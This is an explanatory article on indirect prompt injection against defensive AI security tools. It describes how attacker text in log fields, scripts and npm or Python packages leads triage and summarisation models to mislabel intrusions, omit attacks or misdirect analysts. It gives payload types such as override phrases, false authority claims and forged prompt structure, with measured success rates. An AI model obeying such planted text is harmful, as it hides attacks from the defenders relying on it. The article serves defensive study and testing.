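# How attackers steer defensive AI systems: indirect inputs, overload and prompt injection

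## What defensive AI systems do and why their inputs can mislead them

A defensive AI system is a security tool that uses a machine-learning model, today usually a large language model, to detect attacks, judge suspicious items or respond to intrusions. Most of these tools serve a security operations centre (SOC), the team and tools that watch an organisation's systems for attacks and respond to them. The model reads telemetry, meaning the logs, metrics, traces and alerts that systems record about their own activity, and may also read files, program code and messages. Its output goes to an analyst or straight to another program.

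Much of a defensive AI system's input comes from the attackers it is meant to catch. An attacker chooses which web addresses to request, what to name uploaded files and what comments to put in published code, and all of these can reach the model. Anyone who knows this can write text for the model, or shape its input in other ways, so that the system reaches a wrong conclusion, reaches none, or does damage.

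### Four uses

Triage is the first sorting of alerts or files into those to investigate and those to dismiss. Suppose an alert reports that an engineer used emergency access to a production system at three in the morning. Either the engineer was repairing an outage or an intruder has stolen the account. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) simulates a large cloud provider and includes the prompt that its triage model receives for cases like this. The model gets the alert, up to 25 of the events behind it, and facts about the person, such as their role, usual working hours and whether they are on call. It returns a verdict (malicious, benign or needs review), a confidence between 0 and 1, and the identifiers of the events that support the verdict. A benign verdict with a confidence of 0.7 or more closes the alert. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC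 Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) explains that a closed alert may get no second look, so a wrong closure lets the attack continue unseen, while a wrong escalation takes up an analyst's time.

Malware analysis starts from a file, such as an attachment sent to an employee that matches no known malicious program. A tool extracts the file's readable text and reconstructs its code, then asks the model what the program would do if it ran. The program's author controls every byte of it, including text that has no function in the program. *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (Help Net Security, July 2026) describes malware authors who already plant such text so that AI analysis tools will declare a sample harmless.

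Code and package scanners check files that developers want to use. For example, before a build accepts a new version of a free package from a public registry, a scanner passes the installation script to a model to check whether it collects passwords and sends them elsewhere. Many registries let anyone publish a package, and its comments and documentation come with the code.

In incident response, a model called a response agent can act as well as judge, for example by isolating a computer or changing a setting. Under one policy that Canale simulated, a "malicious" verdict at confidence 0.8 or more immediately cuts off the affected account or machine without human review.

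Surveys that define "AI" broadly find that nearly four in five security teams use it. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), a yearly survey by the security training organisation SANS, found that 79% of 444 respondents use AI or machine-learning tools, including 36% who had made them part of a defined workflow and 43% who had not. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) reported 78%, up from 50% a year earlier, but its sample inflates the figure because all 536 respondents worked for organisations that already used AI or planned to. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) still found 77% in a separate survey.

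These totals include statistical models that long predate language models, so the share of SOCs in which a language model reads raw records is probably lower. The closest figure is Bromiley's, in which 56% reported that their teams use generative AI to analyse logs. For AI in general, 47% used it to investigate incidents, 39% for automated incident response and 67% in application security, which includes code and package scanning. Deployments are often limited. Only 27% of those using AI called theirs mature, and 7% let it operate with very little oversight.

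### How instructions and evidence come to share one prompt

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes how likely each possible next token is, adds one to the sequence, and repeats. A verdict or summary is the text this process produces. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can take in at once. It has to hold everything that should affect the answer, including the operator's instructions, the evidence and the answer so far. Tools therefore cut evidence down before the model reads it. Canale's tool keeps the last 25 events and the first 400 characters of each event's free text.

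The software joins the instructions to the evidence by ordinary text assembly. *The blind sentinel*, the Emerging Evaluations Project's experiment on tools that summarise logs, gives a typical prompt in full. The prompt assigns the model the role of SOC analyst and introduces the log excerpts as its only data. The software pastes the excerpts into a slot that follows, and the prompt ends with a request for a short summary with a green or red status. Once the slot is filled, only wording and position separate the operator's sentences from the log lines. Canale's prompt separates the two more clearly. It puts the fixed instructions in one message and the evidence in a second, as a structured record, and the instructions tell the model to treat every field value as untrusted data. But the model still receives both messages as a single sequence of tokens, with markers between them.

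Suppose an outsider sends a request to an online shop's search page. The outsider fills the search field with a fragment of SQL, the language programs use to query databases, to extract customer records from the shop's database. The user-agent field normally names the visitor's browser, but the outsider uses it to tell the model that the security team knows about this traffic and has cleared it. The web server logs the request in one line, as it does every request, and a triage tool later pastes that line into a prompt. The model then has to assess the attempted break-in from a line that also contains the attacker's message to it.

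A prompt injection is text in a model's input that makes it depart from the task its operator set. The injection is indirect when the text sits in data that the model reads while doing its task, such as a log line or a file. The planted text is called the payload. An attacker can plant a payload in a server's logs just by sending a request, since servers log requests by design. Pandey and Bhujang (2026) tested such payloads in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, and they succeeded anywhere from never to almost always, depending on their wording and the model's task.

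### Why the model keeps no dependable boundary

The shop's log line contains two injections, and the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has compared the two kinds. SQL injection works when a website builds a database command by joining a visitor's input to fixed text, because the database runs any SQL in the input. Parameterised queries prevent this. The programmer writes the command with a placeholder, and the database engine determines what the command does before the visitor's input fills the placeholder. The engine then treats the input as a value, never as an instruction, whatever it contains.

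In December 2025 David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be. A database treats instructions and data as different things, whereas inside a language model "there is only ever 'next token'". The operator's rule and the attacker's sentence affect the output in the same way, by changing which tokens are likely. Developers can mark the data, train the model to give it less weight, or screen it with a guard model (a small classifier that checks text for prompt injection before the main model reads it). All of these add a distinction between instructions and data that the model itself does not have.

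The article proposes a different comparison, with the "confused deputy", a privileged program that someone without those privileges induces to act on their behalf. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy. David C considers language models "inherently confusable", so designers should limit what a misled model can do, and should perhaps not use a model at all where they cannot accept the remaining risk. This advice is awkward for a SOC. A recruiter's tool could reject a CV that contains odd instructions, but a model that reads logs cannot discard hostile text because it has to examine it.

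Model developers try to train models to follow an instruction hierarchy. As *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) describes it, when instructions conflict, the model should follow the developer over the user, and the user over anything a tool returns, which would include a log line. Markers in the token sequence show which text belongs to which source. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how far models rely on those markers. They wrapped identical web text in different markers and trained a simple classifier to identify the marker from a model's internal activations. They then applied it to a short conversation that included the model's own reasoning. The classifier gave the reasoning text an 85% probability of being reasoning under the correct markers, 83% with all markers removed, and 85% when the researchers labelled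 the whole conversation as coming from the user. The rating depended on the style of the text and hardly at all on the markers.

Style also affected whether attacks worked. Ye and colleagues planted forged reasoning that imitated the target model's own. When another model rephrased it, keeping the argument but removing the characteristic style, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a secret file, 2% succeeded where the classifier measured the least confusion about the source of the text, and 70% where it measured the most. The models in the forgery tests were OpenAI's from 2025, and newer ones may well resist these particular forgeries. That resistance could come from memorising the look of known attacks, which would leave a model open to unfamiliar ones, or from tracking the true source of its text, which would make an attack's style irrelevant. Ye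 and colleagues think the evidence so far points to memorisation.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) gives a proof that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible in models that map instructions and data into the same internal space without an enforced separation. Current language models fit that description. The proof does not show how often attacks will succeed, and it would not apply to a design that enforced separation. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists possible designs of this kind, including blocks of data that cannot act as instructions. It describes today's delimiters and role labels as useful engineering but not a hard security boundary.

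Even perfect separation of instructions from data would not fully protect defensive systems. A log field that falsely describes a break-in as approved maintenance contains no instruction, but a triage model has to consider it because true explanations of the same kind clear most alerts. When Canale let an attacker adapt its text to the triage model, the strings that worked were false explanations like this one, with no instructions.

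### The attacker and four aims

The attacker needs very little access or knowledge. Pandey and Bhujang assume a remote attacker who can send traffic to the defender's public services but has no credentials, no access to the internal network and no way to alter the logs once the defender has collected them. The attacker knows that a language model will read the records but doesn't know the wording of its prompt. With malware or packages, the equivalent outsider emails a file or publishes code. Unlike a user trying to talk a chatbot out of its rules, the attacker never converses with the model, and the analyst who does is honest. Some experiments assume a stronger attacker. Canale's adaptive attacker learns the verdict after each attempt, which an outsider could at best infer, for instance from whether the defender blocks them.

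Seymour's *Poisoning the SOC*, a poster at the 2026 hacker conference DEF CON 34, lists four things such a person can gain: suppressed detections, denial of analysis, decoy investigations, and tool calls that the attacker directs. The shop's log line could serve any of these aims.

The line as written is meant to hide an attack. Researchers measure how often this works with the suppression rate, the share of malicious items that the model labels benign. They also use a broader measure, the injection success rate, which is the share of attempts in which the planted text changes the output as the attacker wants. A summary that leaves out the break-in counts as a success under this measure even if it never includes the word "benign".

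The attacker might stop the analysis by putting different text, or much more text, in the user-agent field, so that the model refuses the task or never finishes it. The software around the model then determines the outcome. If the analysis gives no verdict, a system that fails open lets the item through, and one that fails closed holds it back.

An attacker can waste the defender's capacity without making the system misjudge the real attack. Canale judges every detection method by how many attacks it finds while raising at most ten false alarms a day, because analysts' attention is the scarce resource. A few dozen convincing decoys would use up several days of that allowance, and the alert for the real break-in could be left waiting in the queue behind them.

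An attacker can achieve the remaining aim, a harmful response, only where the model's output leads to action. If the line led a response agent to attribute the attack to the shop's own payment provider, the agent might block the provider and stop the shop's sales.

### Precedents before language models

All four aims are older than language models. Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, studied network intrusion detection systems, which copied passing traffic and searched it for strings typical of known attacks. Such a monitor has to predict how the destination computer will treat each packet, and an attacker can make that prediction wrong. In an insertion attack, the sender adds packets that the monitor accepts and the destination rejects, so that the extra characters break up the string the monitor is searching for. An evasion attack uses similar mismatches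 to get packets past the monitor. Denial of service exhausts or crashes the monitor. Because these monitors only listened to traffic, the network then kept running unprotected, which is known as failing open. Ptacek and Newsham tested four of the most popular products and found each vulnerable to all three attacks. They also foresaw intruders feeding a monitor false information to distract security staff or to turn its automatic countermeasures against legitimate users.

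Machine-learning classifiers, which learn to recognise malware from labelled examples, gave attackers a different target. Battista Biggio and colleagues showed in 2013 that adding content to malicious PDF files could make classifiers label them harmless. In 2018 Bojan Kolosnjaji and colleagues added bytes that never run to the end of Windows programs and got them past a neural network that classified files from their raw bytes. The additions changed less than 1% of each file. In 2019 the firm Skylight Cyber got most of the malware it tested past Cylance, a commercial antivirus product, by appending text copied from a popular game.

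These classifiers had learned what typical files look like, which is only partly enough to recognise malice. Canale's tests in 2026 found the same weakness without any attacker. A raw-byte network separated malware from ordinary software almost perfectly, but it gave maliciousness scores above 0.999 to 18% of harmless files built with a set of programming tools absent from its training. To keep false alarms on those files to 1%, it would have had to miss all the malware.

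To evade a classifier of this kind, an attacker usually had to search for bytes that changed its score. The person who sends the shop's request can write the payload in plain English, but relies on the logging software to pass it to the model intact.

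## How attacker-written text reaches the model

The shop's visitor writes the user-agent text but cannot control it after sending it. The text then passes through the defender's web server, log collector, central store, search function and prompt template. Each can shorten, change or drop the text, so an attack can fail before any model reads it.

### From the request to the log line

The visitor controls the web address in the request, which contains the search term and its fragment of SQL, and the headers, which are named fields such as the user agent that a browser sends with every request. The server adds the time, the response code and the source network address, and the visitor cannot write free text into any of these.

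The HTTP standard sets no maximum length for a user agent, but servers do. Apache, a widely used web server, accepts up to 8,190 bytes per header field by default. Tenable's security check *10.3 Ensure the LimitRequestFieldsize Directive is Set to 1024 or Less* allows a limit of at most 1,024 bytes. That still leaves room for about 170 words, more than enough for the visitor's one-sentence claim that the security team has cleared the traffic.

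Servers also alter some characters as they write the log. By default, nginx, another common web server, replaces quotation marks, backslashes, control characters and anything outside the basic Latin set with short codes (Zhuravlev, 2020). A sentence of plain English passes through unchanged, but a payload that needs line breaks, for example to make its ending look like the end of the log, arrives with codes in their place. Pandey and Bhujang describe a successful attack that used line breaks this way, but they tested it on records generated by a script, so it may work less well on logs written by nginx.

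### The fields an outsider can write

The user agent is one of many such fields. Pandey and Bhujang also list web addresses, form data, domain names, email headers and attempted usernames. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) adds the names of files in cloud storage, because the log records whatever name a person requests. An application's error message can also contain an attacker's text if it repeats the visitor's input.

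| Record | Text the outsider chooses | How it gets there |
|---|---|---|
| Web server or firewall log | Web address, user agent, sometimes form data | The outsider sends a request |
| Remote-login log | Attempted username | The outsider fails to log in |
| Windows security log | Attempted username and domain | The outsider fails to log in over the network |
| Domain-name log | The name looked up | The outsider sends a query to the defender's name server |
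| Mail log | Subject line, sender's name, other headers | The outsider sends an email |
| Cloud audit log | File names, request parameters, user agent | The outsider requests a stored file |
| Program or script | Readable strings, comments | The outsider emails or publishes it |
| Document or image | File name, title, author and other metadata | The outsider uploads it |

Where an attacker can put a payload in a file depends on the file's format. Compilers discard comments, so in a compiled program the payload has to go in a string, which is text stored in the program. The string must be unencrypted for an extraction tool to find it. Scripts and published source code keep their comments, which can contain any text without changing what the code does.

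Text in a script can also reach a model through logs, because Windows can log the text of the scripts it runs, including comments. In a talk at Black Hat Asia 2026, Nakajima cited a report by the security firm Sygnia on PowerShell, the scripting language built into Windows. Sygnia added comments to a command that downloads Mimikatz, a password-stealing tool, and the comments caused AI-written summaries to leave out the malicious log entries.

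### Three fields put to the test

SpiderLabs, a research team that moved from the security firm Trustwave to LevelBlue, tried three of these routes in 2025. In each scenario described in LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs*, a model received one log record and a short prompt telling it to summarise logs for security analysts.

In the web server scenario, a payload in the user agent contained instructions for the model to give a different source address in its summary and not mention the change. The model did both. The same text also worked inside the web address. In another scenario, SpiderLabs put a similar payload in the username of a failed login over SSH, a common service for logging in to computers remotely, and a different model also reported the false address.

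In the remaining scenario, SpiderLabs created a decoy by placing a payload in the username and domain of a failed Windows login to make a third model attribute the attempt to a payroll computer. The model named the payroll computer and its supposed address in its summary and recommended that the analyst investigate that address. An attacker could work elsewhere while the analyst was distracted. This scenario usually needs an attacker who is already inside the network, because few organisations expose Windows logins to the internet.

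In all three scenarios, only the summary was false. An analyst who opened the original log record would have seen both the true source address and the payload.

SpiderLabs withheld the Windows scenario while it dealt with an unnamed vendor, which LevelBlue identified in 2026 as Microsoft. The documentation SpiderLabs consulted limited usernames to 20 characters, but the security log recorded 120 characters in the username and another 120 in the domain. SpiderLabs reported this in case Microsoft had overlooked it, and Microsoft decided that it did not meet the threshold for immediate servicing. The report concerned the length of two log fields, not a fault in an AI product. A strict 20-character limit would have stopped this payload, but it would also have removed evidence from the log.

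These were proofs of concept. LevelBlue withheld the models' names and published one response per payload, so the scenarios show that the routes exist but not how often they work. A prompt with a single record also favours the attacker, because nothing else competes for the model's attention.

### Parsing and truncation

A SOC usually collects its logs in a security information and event management system (SIEM), a central store that analysts can search. Before a log line is stored, a parser splits it into named fields. The shop's payload reaches the model only if the parser keeps the full user agent and the triage tool includes that field in its prompt. A parser that stores only the browser's name and version removes the payload. Defenders have a good reason to keep the full text, since it often identifies attack tools.

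Length limits are another obstacle. According to AWS documentation, CloudTrail, which logs requests to Amazon's cloud services, cuts the user agent and the error message at 1 KB each and omits request parameters entirely if they exceed 100 KB. An attacker who could exceed that limit would lose a payload placed in the parameters, but would also remove from the log whatever the parameters revealed about the attack.

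Limits like these mostly stop long payloads. None of the SpiderLabs payloads exceeded 200 characters, so each would have fitted within CloudTrail's limit and even within the 400 characters that Canale's triage tool keeps. Some limits are also rising. AWS's *Amazon CloudWatch Logs increases maximum log event size to 1 MB* (2025) announced an increase from 256 KB for this more general log service, so customers no longer need to cut or split large events. Fuller logs help investigators but also carry more attacker-written text.

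Most experiments skip this part of the path. Pandey and Bhujang acknowledge that real logs contain truncation, parsing errors and vendor-specific fields that "may either help or hurt injection success", but their synthetic logs reproduced none of these. Seymour, who works at Salesforce, tested this part directly. He catalogued the attacker-controlled fields that made it into a production SIEM, then planted text in each one to see whether it reached the agents that read from the SIEM and changed their behaviour. His published abstract does not list those fields or give success rates, but it separates realistic effects from theoretical ones, which suggests that some attacks that work on a bare model fail in a full pipeline.

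### Blocked requests and delayed effects

Text from a blocked request can still reach the model through the logs. If the shop has a web application firewall, which inspects requests before they reach the site, the firewall may recognise the SQL, refuse the request and log it for the security team to study. SecurityWeek reported that the firewall of Cloudflare, which carries about a fifth of web traffic, logs such a request "word for word". SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* describes an attack that used this record to steer an agent. The SpiderLabs usernames similarly entered the logs because the logins failed. Blocking a request may even help the attacker, because analysts are more likely to ask a model about blocked requests than about ordinary traffic.

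The text can also take effect long after it arrives. Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, use the term "passive prompt injection" for payloads that stay in storage until an analyst asks a model about the logs. Suppose the shop keeps its logs for 90 days. The firewall blocks the visitor's request, and nobody looks at it. Six weeks later, an analyst investigating another matter asks the model to summarize all attacks on the search page, and the payload enters the prompt.

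This delay lets an attacker plant the text before the intrusion it is meant to hide. But it also gives the attacker less control, because the defender determines which model reads the text, when, and for what task. For example, a payload written to influence a triage verdict may have no effect on a weekly summary.

### Retrieval

A SIEM holds far more data than a model can read, so software selects the records that go into each prompt. One method starts from an alert and fetches the events behind it. In the shop example, the SQL in the request helps deliver the payload by triggering a detection rule. The rule raises an alert, and the triage tool fetches the log line that caused it, including the user agent.

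In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the software instead searches the stored records for those most relevant to the analyst's question and puts them in the prompt. The Emerging Evaluations Project measured how this affects an attack. The payload, hidden in a user agent, was meant to make a summary direct analysts to the attacker's email address. The experiment covered collections of 10, 50 and 100 log entries, in which the payload appeared once, in several entries, or once in wording that resembled a security event. The project tested five small open models on every combination, for 2,250 runs in total.

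| Log entries | One payload | Repeated payload | Payload worded as a security event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60.4% | 13.6% | 55.6% |
| 50 | 0% | 14.0% | 0%, never retrieved |
| 100 | 0%, never retrieved | 1.2% | 0% |

The average success rate was 16.1%, and attacks failed for two reasons. In two of the nine combinations, the search never selected the payload, so it never reached the models. In others, the search selected it every time but the models ignored it, as with a single payload among 50 entries. Security wording did not reliably get the payload selected, since it failed with 50 entries and succeeded with 100.

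The high rates for 10 entries matter more than such a small number suggests. A production store may hold millions of records, but an analyst often narrows a question to one machine and one hour, and a small company may have few records. The Emerging Evaluations Project points out that good filtering produces the short, relevant selections in which its attack worked best.

The average success rate also varied by model, from 2.4% against Phi-3 Mini to 26.4% against Qwen 2.5 7B. All five models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, so these percentages are a poor guide to current systems. But a payload has no effect on any model unless the search selects it.

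Some tools split their input into pieces and read all of them. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) tested models on system logs that could exceed a context window. Its software cut the logs into chunks of consecutive lines, each small enough to fit in 128,000 tokens with the task instructions, and ran the model on one chunk at a time. This design means the payload always reaches a model, but it directly affects only the answer for its own chunk. An attacker whose activity spans several chunks would need a payload in each.

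### Inside the prompt

In *The Weight of Evidence*, a Microsoft poster at DEF CON 34, Wilson built a triage agent and altered exactly one piece of evidence per trial. Altering a single attacker-controlled field in the prompt could change the agent's verdict, and its reasoning stayed coherent when the verdict changed. An analyst who checked only the written reasoning would have found nothing wrong.

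Karanjai and colleagues measured attack success on a larger scale with LogInject-1.0, a benchmark of 12,847 log entries, of which 2,569 are adversarial. The payloads aimed to conceal activity, create false alarms, leak information, or take over the model's output. Across three models, the attacks succeeded 83.4% of the time on average and 88.2% at most.

The abstract identifies the models only as production systems and calls the test conditions the "baseline" without describing them. The baseline probably lacked input filtering, prompt hardening (instructions that tell the model to distrust the data) and output validation (checks on the finished answer), because the study adds these as its defences. One in five benchmark entries is adversarial, far more than most real logs would contain. The 83.4% figure is therefore better evidence of how unprotected models respond to a payload than of how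 often an outsider's single request would succeed.

Karanjai and colleagues also tested Context Stitching, which spreads the payload over several log entries. In the shop's case, the visitor would send several requests, each with a harmless-looking fragment in its user agent. A filter that examines entries one by one finds nothing to remove, but the model reads the fragments together. This succeeded 76.4% of the time, only seven points below the average for the baseline attacks. The method depends on the earlier steps, because the message breaks if the search selects only three of five fragments or a chunk boundary falls between them.

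With all three defences in place, 8.4% of attacks still succeeded, which Karanjai and colleagues give as a 90.4% reduction. Those figures imply a starting rate of about 87.5%, so they probably describe the most vulnerable model and not the average of the three models. An outsider can also try again with almost no effort. At a success rate of 8.4%, eight independent attempts would have an even chance of at least one success. Attempts are unlikely to be fully independent, since a payload that fails once against a model will often fail again, and an attacker would do better to vary the wording.

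Text in cloud logs can also reach models that act on what they read. *LogJack* (2026) hid 42 payloads in five kinds of cloud logs and tested them on agents that diagnose and repair cloud systems. The tests covered eight models from seven providers, with 160 trials per model under each of three sets of instructions. The study separately counted cases where an agent adopted the attacker's command word for word and cases where the planted text influenced its behaviour less directly.

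## Changing the verdict with false authority and forged structure

Even after an attacker's text reaches the prompt, whether it changes the model's answer depends heavily on its wording, and the best-known wording now fails most of the time.

### Four kinds of payload

Pandey and Bhujang sort payloads into four classes. The shop's visitor could put any of them in the user-agent field.

- A direct override orders the model to disregard its earlier instructions and call the traffic benign.
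- A claim of authority presents the same judgement as coming from someone whose word would count, such as an administrator who has put the traffic on an approved list.
- Forged structure imitates the parts of the prompt that the operator's software wrote. The visitor might write the tag that ends the log excerpt, then a line that looks like a finished verdict, so that the verdict seems to stand outside the evidence.
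- Disguised encoding makes an instruction look like machine-generated data, in the hope that a filter searching for suspicious phrases will miss it.

The visitor's original message, that the security team knows about the traffic and has cleared it, is a claim of authority.

### How often each kind worked

Pandey and Bhujang tested the four classes in May 2026 under 48 conditions, one for each combination of payload class, task and defence. Every condition used 200 records that a program had generated from templates, 120 malicious and 80 benign. The malicious records covered six kinds of attack, including SQL injection and password guessing with stolen credentials, and the program added a payload to one randomly chosen field of each. Depending on the task, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, then labelled the record benign, suspicious or malicious, summarised it, or recommended a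 response.

The weakest of the four defence modes had no protection, and its prompt consisted of a role for the model and the record. Structured prompting put tags around each field and told the model that field values were untrusted data. The third mode added a filter that replaced likely injection phrases with a placeholder. Constrained output used the structured prompt without the filter and forced the answer into a fixed form, such as one of the three labels or one of three prewritten recommendations.

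An attack on a label succeeded if the model chose "benign". An attack on a recommendation succeeded if the model advised doing nothing or discouraged escalation. An attack on a summary succeeded if the summary followed the planted instruction, left out the intrusion, or ended with a benign judgement that the record contradicted. The table shows the success rates for the two attack classes that often worked.

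| Task | Payload | No defence | Structured prompting | Structured, with filter | Constrained output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Claimed authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Label | Forged structure | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summary | Claimed authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summary | Forged structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Recommendation | Claimed authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
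| Recommendation | Forged structure | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

With 120 malicious records per condition, the margin of error is roughly seven to nine percentage points, so the small differences mean little.

Direct overrides never got a malicious record labelled benign, even with no defence. Pandey and Bhujang link this to training, since "ignore previous instructions" is the most familiar injection and developers train models against it. Their simulated analyst, built from older published results, predicted that direct overrides would succeed 92% of the time.

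This resistance is limited, though. Direct overrides still spoiled up to 15% of summaries and 9% of recommendations. The 15% occurred with the filter on, perhaps because the filter removed the phrase that revealed the attack but left the false verdict in place. LevelBlue also changed a source address with a plain instruction that claimed no authority. The instruction was to alter one detail in a summary the model was already writing, which may be easier than getting the model to drop its task.

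Disguised encoding failed in all 12 conditions, but this is weak evidence about encoding because Pandey and Bhujang never encoded the text. They put the name of an encoding scheme in front of an ordinary direct override, so they tested little more than whether a misleading prefix would make an already failed attack work.

### Why models accept the other two

A claim of authority gives the model a reason to change its verdict, and true reasons of this kind clear most real alerts. Pandey and Bhujang think GPT-4o mini still recognised the attack in these records but gave it less weight because of the claim. Structured prompting cut the attack's success rate on labels from 68% to 15%, probably because the tags made it clearer that the supposed administrator's message came from a visitor's user-agent field.

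Forged structure exploits models' tendency, measured by Ye and colleagues, to judge the source of text more by its style than by its markers. In one of Pandey and Bhujang's successful attacks, a web address contained an obvious SQL injection, followed by a fake end to the log and a benign classification. The model's summary described routine application traffic.

Summaries are more vulnerable than labels because they leave the model more to decide. It has to choose which evidence matters, what to leave out and how to express doubt, and a payload can influence each choice. With no defence, forged structure almost never produced an explicit "benign" in a summary, yet 96% of the summaries omitted the attack, softened it or concluded that nobody needed to act. Software that checked summaries for a benign label would have missed nearly all of these. The broader test for summaries probably explains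 only a little of the gap between the two tasks. In every condition of the labelling task, Pandey and Bhujang found that the model downgraded fewer than 8% of records without calling them benign.

On labels, constrained output raised the success of claimed authority to 33%, from 15% with structured prompting alone, even though it leaves the model no room to repeat an attacker's words. The increase is too large to put down to chance. Pandey and Bhujang point out that the constraint applies only to the answer, after the model has read the claim. They argue that when the model then has to pick from a short list, deference to the supposed administrator leads it to label more doubtful cases benign. They didn't test this explanation, and it doesn't fit well with a list that included "suspicious" as a middle option.

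Averaged over all tasks and payloads, attacks succeeded 26.6% of the time with no defence, 17.3% with structured prompting, 13.2% with the filter and 11.8% with constrained output. These averages make the defences look more effective than they are, because two payload classes that hardly ever worked make up half of each average. For claimed authority and forged structure alone, attacks succeeded about 50% of the time with no defence, 24% with constrained output and 23% with the filter.

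These results come from synthetic records and one small model that newer ones have long since surpassed, and the attacker never learned from a failed attempt. The percentages are therefore a poor forecast for a SOC today. The finding that a plausible reason or a convincing imitation works better than an order is more likely to carry over.

### Forged structure against larger models

Nakajima's *The Dark Side of Autonomy* (Black Hat Asia 2026) tested a payload that combined the two stronger classes. The target was a model that investigates computers through Velociraptor, a forensic tool. The model receives Velociraptor's results in JSON, a data format that uses brackets and quotation marks to show where each item begins and ends. Engineers often assume that this structure protects against injection.

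In this scenario, the attacker already controls a Windows computer. They create a scheduled task, a command that Windows runs at set times, and put the payload in the command's arguments. The payload starts with closing brackets, so that the data seems to end there, followed by a fake order from the security administrator to ignore the task and report a clean scan. When the analyst asks the model to check the computer for anything suspicious, Velociraptor collects the scheduled tasks, including the payload.

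Nakajima ran the attack 50 times against each of four models under each of four analyst prompts, for a total of 800 trials. The strictest prompt set out the steps of the investigation and required an answer in an exact JSON format. The other three were progressively more casual.

| Analyst's prompt | gpt-oss-120B | Qwen3-235B | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict JSON | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
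| Concise evaluation | 34% | 100% | 44% | 10% |
| Brief review | 96% | 100% | 72% | 34% |
| Casual request | 74% | 98% | 88% | 0% |

The average was 3% under the strict prompt and about 63% under the other three. The same attack can nearly always work or never work, depending on how an honest analyst phrases the request.

These results look like the opposite of Pandey and Bhujang's, where a fixed answer form made one attack stronger, but two differences between the experiments may explain this. Nakajima's strict prompt also required the model to list its reasons and name notable tasks, which directs its attention to the evidence. In addition, Nakajima's payload demanded one particular sentence, and the required format had no field for it. A payload that supplied false values for the format's own fields would test the strict prompt more fairly, but Nakajima reports none.

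Nakajima also showed planted text that misdirects the analyst by making the model report the ordinary update task of Microsoft's Edge browser as malicious, with invented reasons. In another version, a suspicious web server returned the payload in a header when the agent looked up the server. Nakajima gives no success rates for either version.

Smaller models can be even easier to mislead. The Emerging Evaluations Project disguised its payload as part of the SOC's own reporting procedure. With only ten log entries in the prompt, Qwen 2.5 7B followed it 100% of the time and Mistral 7B 98%. However, size and age do not fully explain how well models resist, because Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of Nakajima's attempts, while the much larger Qwen3-235B resisted only under the strict prompt. The security company Elastic failed to inject Claude Opus 4.6.

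### Attempts in real malware

Attackers have started to write text meant to influence AI analysts, but the publicly known cases so far are only attempts. The earliest widely reported one, in June 2025, was a direct override. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a program called Skynet that someone in the Netherlands had uploaded anonymously to VirusTotal, a service that scans files for malware. Its strings included an order to forget all previous instructions, act as a calculator and report that there was no malware. Check Point Research gave the code to OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, and both carried on with the analysis. The program looked half finished, so its author may only have been experimenting.

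In a working theft operation, a package called eslint-plugin-unicorn-ts-2 on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code, imitated a popular tool for checking code. When installed, it collected the machine's environment variables, which often include passwords and access keys, and sent them to the attacker. Koi Security found a line of text in version 1.2.1 that the program never used. The line combined a direct override, an instruction to forget everything, with a false assurance that the code was legitimate and had been tested in an internal sandbox.

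The Hacker News (2025) counted 18,988 downloads of the package, but nothing connects them to the planted text. Scanners had identified an earlier version as malicious in February 2024, but npm never removed it. Koi Security states that it does not know whether the text fooled any tool, though its own tool flagged the package because of that line.

In June 2026, StepSecurity reported a block of text at the top of a malicious file in Python packages for machine learning and biology. The text told any model reading the file to ignore the disguised code below, classify the package as verified and clean, and write a safe report. The attackers, whose campaign StepSecurity calls Hades, had compromised seven packages to steal credentials. StepSecurity warns that scanners that pass raw text to a model could return a false verdict, but it names no scanner that did. The security firm ESET, which reviewed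 several such cases, adds that another company, Socket, found forged structure in packages from the same broader campaign, in the form of fabricated system instructions, again with no known success. The same attackers may have had more than one aim. *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026) describes a sample from a related wave whose text was meant to prevent any verdict.

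In a test of PowerShell logs, Sygnia achieved what these attackers attempted, using comments to hide a Mimikatz download from AI summaries. The comments, which Nakajima quotes, presented the download as an authorised attack exercise in which the model's job was to write a summary that overlooked the obvious signs. They also noted that the analyst would see the raw log anyway, which made the omission sound harmless. The result shows that a pretext can work on logs of commands that have run, but Sygnia ran the test itself and Nakajima's account includes no success rate.

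Public reports probably undercount successful injections, because once a tool has marked a file clean, nobody may examine it again and see the kind of odd string that researchers can find after a failed attempt.

### Reassuring text in code review

Code review tools offer the best measurements of how false reassurance works, because researchers can keep a flaw in place and change only the words around it. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (2026) notes that most such systems do not separate instructions from code, so if a comment claims someone has already reviewed a function, only the model's judgement prevents it from dismissing the flaw.

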